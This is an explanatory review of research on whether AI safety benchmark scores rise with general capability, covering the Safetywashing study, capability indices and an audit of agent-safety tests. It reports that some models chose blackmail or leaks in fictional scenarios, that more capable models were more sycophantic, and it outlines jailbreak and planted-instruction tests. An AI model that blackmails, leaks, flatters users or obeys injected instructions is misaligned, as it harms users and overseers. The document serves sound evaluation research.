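# Do robustness, calibration and safety measures track general capability in machine learning?

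## What does it mean for a safety measure to track capability?

A safety measure tracks capability when models that rank high on one also tend to rank high on the other. Capability scores measure how well a system does its task, such as sorting images, answering questions or steering a vehicle. Safety and reliability scores measure properties such as whether the system still works in unfamiliar conditions, whether its stated confidence fits its accuracy, and whether it helps a user who wants to do harm. As models have grown, many safety scores have improved along with capability scores, some have stayed flat and a few have got worse.

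Whether safety tracks capability matters to governments as well as to engineers. A state has reason to want its rival's military AI to be free of accidents, because a misidentified aircraft or a false alarm could start a fight that neither side intended. It might therefore consider sharing the methods that make its own systems safer. But those methods might also make the rival's systems better at their military work. Judging that risk requires defining the claim that safety tracks capability, because people may mean quite different things by it.

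### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred science questions with known answers. General capability is what a model's scores on many benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and practical tasks have in common, and researchers usually summarize it as one number. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which developers often don't disclose. In *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmark scores rise with capability, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) estimate missing compute figures by multiplying six by the number of training tokens (the fragments into which software cuts text) and by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

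A base model is a language model trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues analyse the two groups separately because the extra training can shift a safety score by itself.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training. The difference may be unintended, as when a system trained on photographs of clear skies encounters fog; researchers call this distribution shift. An adversary may also alter the inputs to make the system fail, and resistance to that is called adversarial robustness. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. For example,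 a model may be able to flatter its users but seldom do so. Assurance is the work an organisation does, through testing, evidence and argument, to justify confidence that a system will behave as intended.

### How many benchmarks become one number

A single number for capability makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and in practice they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's own notes on the analysis count 15 benchmarks and swap the two category figures, so the difference between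 those figures is less reliable than the overall correlation.

The agreement should also be discounted somewhat, because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. And when the models on a benchmark span many years, almost any other test will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete and cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 leaves far more room for disagreement. Likewise, any safety score that improved over the past six years will seem to track capability in a sample that covers those years.

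One of two common ways to extract the single number is principal component analysis. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales the columns to the same average and spread, and finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score. The share of the total variation it captures shows how much information the score keeps. Ren and colleagues put this share at about 71% for their chat models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half on a newer and more varied set of benchmarks.

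The other way comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

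A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other values to match.

The slope α shows how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level of difficulty. Epoch AI's worked example compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, scores of 20% and 80% are 2 ln 4 / α index points apart, which is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

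Little variation remains after the first component. Epoch AI found a second component at the edge of statistical significance and no others distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component do well at operating computers and doing office tasks, but badly for their general level at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

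Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. The answer affects what states could safely share, because a method that improves one property is more likely to leave the others unchanged if abilities are separate.

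### Doubts about the single scale

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely stands in for model size rather than capability. When Kearns fitted results from a public leaderboard with a statistical model that explicitly accounts for size, the dominant factor dropped out and the overall fit improved. If Kearns is right, a safety score that appears to track capability may only be tracking the number of parameters.

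Release date is another possible explanation for why benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzes models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyze people's scores on a battery of intelligence tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation. When Krakauer subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted, that share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So release date explains part of the pattern, but models that score well for their date on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others. Krakauer also borrows a distinction from psychology between a general factor that statistically summarizes test results and one that exists in the mind and causes them.

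Krakauer also claims that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The last group contains four models, and Krakauer concedes that samples this small cannot settle the matter. When all the models are analysed together, the share stays above 90% throughout.

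More recent work compares people as well as models, and a single scale clearly does not fit both. Most humans find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore fits four separate skills: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks with many steps) and older question-answering tests. Four skills predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did. But only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled in, and the fit settled on one set of skills only after the lab built in assumptions about which test-takers should outrank others. Four is a convenient number of skills that better data could well change.

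The index's units are also disputed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, replies that the equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve the method assumes, and that other curves fit about as well. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared the S-curve with a clipped straight line, which by Lewis's account explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation respectively. Lewis adds that benchmark designers aim their tests at current models, so a batch of hard new coding tests will shift the whole scale in favour of models that are good at coding. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that raw scores mostly lack natural units.

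Lewis does accept that a model that scores higher is probably better, even if nobody can say by how much. Much of the research on safety and capability depends only on how models rank.

### Correlation and slope

The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which is based on ranks instead of scores. For example, five hypothetical models, A to E, could each be ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on capability and on safety.

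| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two pairs of neighbouring models have swapped places, and the order is otherwise the same. If safety had fallen with every rise in capability, the result would have been −1.

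Ren and colleagues apply this calculation to real models and call the result the capability correlation. They first make sure that a higher score always means a safer model, for example by counting the share of attacks that failed instead of the share that succeeded. They also warn that a low correlation is weak evidence about whether a benchmark is good. A test that returned random numbers would also have a low correlation.

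A Spearman rank correlation of 0.8 across five models is weak evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and eight of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in fifteen.

The correlation also doesn't measure how much the safety score changes with capability. Suppose five models have capability scores of 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. In one case their safety scores are 42, 34, 55, 78 and 70 out of 100. In another they are 70.2, 70.1, 70.3, 70.5 and 70.4. The models rank in the same order both times, so the rank correlation is 0.8 in both cases. But a straight line fitted to the scores rises by 10 safety points for every 10 points of capability in the first case, and by 0.08 in the second. In the second case, the more capable models are not safer in any practical sense. Ren and colleagues found something close to this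 in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that counts harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. Its scores had some correlation with capability but hardly changed from one model to the next.

Slopes are worth reporting for that reason, but Lewis's objection applies to them. Stretching one end of the capability scale would change the slope without changing any ranks. Comparing two safety scores on the same capability scale is reasonable, but reading a bend in a single line as a real change in the rate of progress is much riskier.

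### The claims behind the word

Saying that safety tracks capability conflates at least three claims. The cross-model claim is that, among existing models, the more capable ones have higher safety scores. The scaling claim is that making a model larger, with more data and compute but an otherwise unchanged recipe, causes its safety score to rise. The method claim is that a particular technique for improving safety also raises general capability, an effect known as capability spillover.

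Correlations across models are direct evidence only about the cross-model claim. Ren and colleagues suggest that scaling alone can raise many safety scores, which is plausible because they find that these scores also rise with training compute. But the developers who spend the most on compute may also have the newest data and the largest safety teams, which could raise the scores too. A clean test would be to train one family of models at several sizes and hold everything else fixed.

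An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Several firms sell software that recognises vehicles in photographs. Accuracy in clear weather measures capability, and accuracy in fog measures safety.

Suppose the firms with the best software can also afford thousands of foggy photographs for training. General accuracy and accuracy in fog then rise together from firm to firm, so the cross-model claim is true. The other two claims are false, because a larger model trained without those photographs does no better in fog, and adding them improves accuracy only in fog.

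Suppose instead that enlarging any firm's model does help in fog, but only the firms with small models buy foggy photographs. The photographs then offset the advantage of size, and the ranking of firms shows no pattern. The photographs still help only in fog, so only the scaling claim holds.

In the last version, only the method claim holds. No firm has yet trained on foggy photographs, size makes no difference in fog, and the firms' fog scores vary for unrelated reasons, such as the cameras they use. Then somebody does train on foggy photographs and finds that the software learns to rely more on the shapes of vehicles and less on their colour, which raises accuracy in all weathers.

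A government deciding what to share most needs to know whether the method claim is true, because the rival would apply the shared technique to its own models. In the case where the rich firms bought the photographs, a correlation near 1 would have made the technique look dangerous to share, although it had no effect on clear-weather accuracy. In the case where nobody had tried the technique, a correlation near zero would have made it look harmless, although sharing it would have improved the rival's software in every kind of weather.

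The direct test of whether a safety technique affects capability is to train two copies of the same model, one with the technique and one without, and compare them on capability benchmarks. A general index may be the wrong measure for a narrow military system. Epoch AI itself says that highly specialised models may get low index values despite being very capable in their own domain, so the comparison has to include the job the system is for. Assurance methods are a partial exception because a testing protocol doesn't change a model's parameters and so cannot raise its capability score by itself. But a rival that trusts its weapons more because of testing may also field them sooner.

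## How many safety benchmarks rise with capability?

About half of the safety benchmarks in wide use in 2024 ranked language models in much the same order as capability benchmarks did. Ren and colleagues found this while looking for benchmarks that lend themselves to "safetywashing", their word for passing off capability gains as safety progress. The figure concerns only the cross-model claim, about how existing models rank. It also depends on which models the team compared, and two studies from 2026 suggest that this choice matters a lot.

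### How the 2024 study worked

Ren and colleagues collected scores for 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks covering common-sense reasoning, logic, school and competition mathematics, medical questions and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis to combine these into a single capability score for each model, giving more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and Llama-3 8B scored 1.10. The lowest of the published examples was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which scored −7.56. Larger models did not always score higher. Falcon 40B scored only 0.54, below Llama-3 8B, which has a fifth as many parameters.

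The team then computed the capability correlation of each safety benchmark. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of capability, using the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo classification test.

Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so their 82% is 0.82 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. For a sense of what counts as high, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82, and that the twelve capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average among the chat models. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 0.40 as low.

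### Results by area

The table gives the results for chat models, where a higher score always means a safer model. For the two calibration rows, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, instead of the capability score, and did not report a correlation with compute.

| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
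|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | Conversation that a judging model rates well | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes in blind comparisons | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Few harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |
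| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | No stereotyped guesses when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Few stereotypes about race, gender, religion and similar traits | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Oversight | GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
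| Oversight | QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Confidence close to actual accuracy | 0.20 | – |
| Calibration | Brier score | Small squared errors in stated probabilities | 0.96 | – |
| Altered text | ANLI | Correct answers on examples that fooled earlier models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Altered text | AdvGLUE | Correct answers despite typos and paraphrases | 0.66 | 0.69 |
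| Altered text | AdvGLUE++ | The same under stronger alterations | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | Refusing a disguised harmful request | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Jailbreaks | TAP | Refusing requests that another model has rephrased | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Jailbreaks | GCG | Refusing requests with a computed suffix attached | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | Wrong answers on biosecurity questions | −0.88 | −0.91 |
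| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | Wrong answers on chemical security questions | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, cyber | Wrong answers on cybersecurity questions | −0.86 | −0.86 |

Ten of the 22 rows have correlations above 0.40, which fits Ren and colleagues' summary of "around half". However, they also class strong negative correlations as low, such as MACHIAVELLI's −0.50. If a strong negative correlation also counts as tracking capability, six more rows pass the threshold. The remaining six, which are weak in either direction, are the three bias tests, RMS calibration error and two of the three jailbreak sets.

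The average of 0.675 is also a rather low standard. It comes from correlating single noisy tests with each other, whereas the study correlates each safety benchmark with a composite of twelve tests, which contains less noise. The 70.8% figure gives a fairer standard. The share of variation that a first component captures equals its average squared correlation with the individual benchmarks, so a typical capability benchmark correlates with the composite at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, ANLI and QuALITY reach or nearly reach that level. Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, clearly tracks capability but also measures something else.

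Measures within the same area of safety research can correlate differently with capability. BBQ is the clearest example, because both halves use the same kind of question about stereotypes. The correlation with capability is −0.37 when the text leaves the answer open, but 0.77 when the text settles the answer and the question becomes a test of reading. BBQ included the second half only as a contrast, yet Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Measures in other areas also differ. Brier scores improve with capability because they also reward accuracy. Scores on tests with fixed altered text rise with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests do not. More capable models recognised moral considerations better but gave in more often to the user's opinion.

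GPQA and QuALITY are in the table because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Both are plainly exams. Ren and colleagues call this the jangle fallacy, a term from psychology for the belief that two things must differ because they have different names.

WMDP's large negative figures arise because its score falls as accuracy rises, and a model that knows more in general also knows more about pathogens. Ren and colleagues regard this as obvious and consider WMDP useful for testing methods that remove or block such knowledge. They also point out that a more capable model may give more truthful answers and also be more useful to someone building a weapon, so a rise in many safety scores does not mean that total risk has fallen.

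### What Ren and colleagues conclude from it

For most areas, the paper gives verbal arguments for and against working on the problem, then reports the correlations, which often contradict the arguments. On bias, for example, one argument holds that the problem will solve itself because larger models understand racism better, so people can simply instruct them not to discriminate. But none of the scores on the three main bias tests rose much with capability. The team concludes that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to which safety properties will improve by themselves, and that researchers should measure the correlations instead.

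They advise anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and designers to look for properties that do not correlate with capability. They also advise developers not to claim safety progress from a score that would have risen anyway with a larger model.

Ren and colleagues doubt that an agreement to compare safety methods only on the same model would be enough, because such conventions have rarely lasted. Early benchmarks of robustness to corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, came with metrics that corrected for a model's general accuracy, but later work drifted back to uncorrected scores. Ren and colleagues also name pressures that work against such conventions: research from safety teams tends to count as safety research whatever it contains, companies want to look responsible, and scientists describe their work in the terms that funders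 favour.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, uses the correlations to argue that researchers should work on safety problems that don't shrink as models grow, because the others will shrink anyway. The title refers to Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observes that methods able to exploit more compute keep overtaking methods designed for a fixed amount of it. The summary adds that if AI systems begin to automate AI research, the compute set aside for safety may be small, and using it on goals that amount to making models smarter would be a waste. The advice excludes benchmarks designed to detect whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, since nobody tries to raise the score on those.

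The summary also recommends that training techniques ideally tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that they improve with every larger model. This is compatible with the advice on benchmarks, because a property that rises with capability needs no more special effort, and a benchmark is most useful for properties that do not yet rise with it. But combining the two recommendations assumes that a correlation found in one generation of models holds in the next.

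### How much the correlations can bear

A reader of the online summary pointed out that more capable models are usually newer, and that newer models have had more safety work. The correlation might then reflect the history of the field more than the benchmark itself. If developers start to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, for example, WMDP scores will begin to rise with capability. The reader added that a researcher could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models that had received a lot of safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will remain as models scale.

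Results from base models partly address the reader's objection. Base models have not yet had the further training in which developers do much of their safety work, so if that work produced the pattern, the pattern should fade among them. It fades only somewhat. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 0.70 among base models and 0.81 among chat models. The figures are 0.64 and 0.79 for MT-Bench, and −0.66 and −0.67 for sycophancy. Safety training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in these three cases, but better training text in newer models could still be, or model size. Among base models, the capability score and training compute correlate at 0.965, so Kearns could well be right that the capability factor largely stands in for the number of parameters.

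The author also thought the method makes most sense within one class of models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. An early draft of the paper emphasized this more. According to the summary, correlations change over time. TruthfulQA scores seemed to correlate less with capability among weaker models than they did by 2024, and the team thought the correlation for sycophancy might change in the same way.

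Another reader asked about slopes. The paper says that a benchmark suits safetywashing when its correlation and its slope are both high, but it mostly reports correlations. For a straight line fitted to two sets of scores,

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores).

So once the correlation is known, the reader argued, the slope adds only the spread of the safety scores, and it would be clearer to report that spread directly. Alternatively the team could report the slope alone, since a benchmark helps a company exaggerate only if its score rises a lot with capability. (The formula holds for the ordinary correlation between scores. With Spearman's rank version it is only approximate.)

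One author replied that they had not thought closely about the choice of measure and had wanted a single standard for all benchmarks. They accepted that the spread of scores expresses the point more naturally. If weak and strong models get nearly the same score, a method aimed at the safety property will usually produce a gain that stands out, and nobody could mistake a larger model for progress. They added that this is not always so, and that scores may bunch together for reasons unrelated to the quality of the test. The exchange weakens the count of one half, because a benchmark may belong to that half even if its scores hardly differ between models. TruthfulQA scores do differ, with slopes in the paper of 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models.

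The choice of models is another problem. The summary describes the models as open, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and the published examples date from 2024 or earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems of that time and out of date for today's. The published scores also cover models ranging from half a billion parameters to one of the largest open models then available. Such a wide range of sizes can make almost any test seem to track capability, as can a wide range of release dates.

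The sample of 26 models is also small. If the models were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.39 or more, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so the threshold of 0.40 is close to the minimum needed to distinguish a correlation from zero. The 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.6. But the models are not independent. Of the eight chat models whose capability scores appear in the paper's main text, three come from Meta and two from Mistral. Models from one developer share data, methods and safety policy, so two of them provide less evidence than two models from different companies, but the Spearman calculation gives every model equal weight.

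Ren and colleagues recommend seeking out safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, though they warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Their advice still gives designers a reason to prefer low correlations, and a later audit of safety tests for AI agents contains a clear example of what can go wrong.

### An audit of tests for agents

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In the preprint *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a company choosing a model for an agent could substitute any one agent-safety score for the others. The five independent researchers ran four benchmarks, using each benchmark's official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers.

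In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent has 300 cases in which a tool's output contains planted instructions, and the score is the share of attacks that fail. AgentHarm has 44 harmful multi-step tasks, and its safety score falls as the model completes more of each task. AgentDojo also tests models against planted instructions, but only five models had usable results, too few for any conclusion. The team measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions in the hardest part of GPQA.

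R-Judge's headline score turned out to be obtainable without any judgement. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could to some degree tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702.

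R-Judge's correlation with capability depends on the score used. Among 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records), and 0.16 for specificity (the success rate on safe records). A program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect specificity of 1, yet specificity would be the preferable safety measure under the 2024 advice because it correlates least with capability. F1 and balanced accuracy also measure the ability to spot danger, which capable models have more of and which a buyer would want.

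Two of the audit's early correlations shrank sharply as more models were added. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm scores and specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even the result for 18 models was unstable, since leaving out a single developer could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. The correlation between specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to the 0.16 reported for 20.

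It is easier to show that the benchmarks disagree than that any of them correlates with capability. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, at 0.89, and the worst specificity on R-Judge, at 0.04. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well by refusing or by being incompetent. The InjecAgent score covers only valid outputs, which made up between 39% and 100% of each model's outputs. More capable models produced more valid outputs (a correlation of 0.55), so capability affects which cases count.

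### Capability, competence and restraint

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with three tests outside the four benchmarks. One measured success at 40 retail customer-service tasks. Another put the model into fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded how often it did neither over 100 decisions. The third measured resistance to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak prompts. The team later repeated the calculation for the last two tests with newer models added.

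| Outcome | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | After adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original models, the more capable ones tended to be better at completing tasks but to show less restraint. Restraint varied widely, with Mistral-Large choosing blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the 20 models with both results, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with task completion and −0.41 with restraint. The difference between these correlations, about 1.0 with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, is more certain than either correlation alone. It stayed large whichever developer the team left out.

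The correlation of −0.44 is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so it could be negative or positive. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 added models and −0.16 across all 40, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Before collecting the last batch, the team predicted a combined correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but the interval still included −0.44. The larger set is therefore consistent with no relation, a weak negative one, or one as strong as the original estimate. The team did not run the added models on the retail tasks, so it is unknown whether the contrast between competence and restraint holds for them.

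How well a model avoids blackmail and leaks seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability. Within a single company's models, the correlation between capability and this behavior was +0.71 for five models from Anthropic and +0.59 for eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 for five Qwen models and −1.00 for four from Mistral. The average over six companies, weighted by the number of models, was −0.14. Among models with about the same capability score, o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, xAI's Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Each company contributes only a few models, so each within-company figure is weak evidence on its own. Together they suggest that a correlation across all models partly reflects which companies are in the sample.

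One result suggests that a safety property varies independently of capability. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on AgentHarm and on the jailbreak test, subtracted the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what remained. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72, and resampling the developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they should agree, and the result does not extend to other kinds of safety. After subtracting the effect of capability, the team found no significant relation between the remaining safety scores and any of the three outside tests. This is weak evidence that no relation exists, because with panels this small the analysis could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6.

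The researchers acknowledge several limits of the audit. They ran each model once per benchmark. They wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but no independent party dated the notes, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and reasoning on exam questions, so a model's skill at using tools may explain some of what remains after their adjustment.

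### Pooling models and languages

A researcher with few models can get more data points by testing each model under several conditions. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ten countries and their main languages, using 5,500 cases checked by native speakers. For each country, 450 prompts are designed to trick a model into helping with a harmful act, often one tied to local conditions, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Another 100 cases hide a cultural mistake inside an ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people consider that disrespectful. The benchmark measures the share of attacks that succeed and, for the cultural cases, the share of relevant answers in which the model identifies the mistake.

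The ten leading models in the study differed far more than the ten countries did. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 98.8% of the time against Mistral-Large-3. Models that resisted attacks also tended to notice cultural mistakes, and the correlation between attack success and cultural awareness was −0.74. But the three models with publicly available parameters accounted for most of that correlation. Among the other seven it was −0.27, which could easily be chance with so few models.

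Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, many of them small. Some appeared safe because they could not follow the conversation. Attacks succeeded only 8.0% of the time against the French model CroissantLLM, but 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29.1% were real refusals. It scored near chance on a general knowledge test. Of the seven country-specific models with an attack success rate under 35%, four gave more irrelevant answers than refusals. A safety score that counts such answers as safe will overrate weak models, and can create a negative correlation between safety and capability that does not reflect what capable models are inclined to do.

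To see whether general ability explained the safety results, Choi and colleagues gave the ten leading models 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in each of the ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of −0.47 with attack success and +0.84 with cultural awareness. Taken at face value, more knowledge went with fewer successful attacks and, more strongly, with better awareness of local norms.

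The team then subtracted each model's average and each language's average from the scores. The correlation with attack success fell to −0.03, and the correlation with cultural awareness fell to +0.23. Languages also differed in safety in ways that accuracy did not explain. Korean, for example, had the lowest average accuracy of the ten languages, at 84.4%, but the second-highest cultural awareness, at 59.8%.

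Subtracting the model averages and the language averages also removes the differences between models, so the drop does not prove that capability and safety are unrelated among these models. Suppose model A scores 90 on knowledge in English and 84 in Turkish, and 95 and 85 on safety. Model B scores 75 and 69 on knowledge, and 50 and 40 on safety. Model A is ahead on both measures in both languages, and the pooled data show a strong relation. But each model loses 6 points on knowledge and 10 on safety from English to Turkish, so every entry is zero after the subtraction and the relation disappears.

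The adjusted figures measure whether a model is safer in languages where it is unusually knowledgeable, given its general level and the general difficulty of the language. Models were no safer against attacks in those languages, and only slightly better on cultural awareness. There was little room for a stronger result, since average accuracy differed by only about five points between the best and worst languages. The adjusted figures don't measure whether the more capable models are also safer. For that question, the 100 data points reduce to ten, one for each model.

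## Do more accurate systems hold up when conditions change or a task is repeated?

Image classifiers that are more accurate on familiar photographs are usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, and researchers can often predict by how much. Software agents solve considerably more tasks than they did in early 2024, but they are only slightly more likely to get the same result each time they repeat a task.

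### A straight line for image classifiers

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a wide range of models, from old statistical methods to modern neural networks, on each of several collections of labelled images. They tested every model on held-out images from the same collection (the familiar data) and on images from another source or a later date (the shifted data). They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on the familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis. The project involved more than 3,000 trained models, and for many kinds of shift the points fell very close to a straight line.

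In one test, models classified satellite images by what they showed. The familiar images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted ones from 2016 to 2018. Each model's score was its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. Across 162 models, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in this score on the later images. The table gives this and other results. An R² of 1 means that every point lies exactly on the line.

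| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A newly collected set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected set of the same kind | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
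| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with random pixel noise | – | 0.44 |

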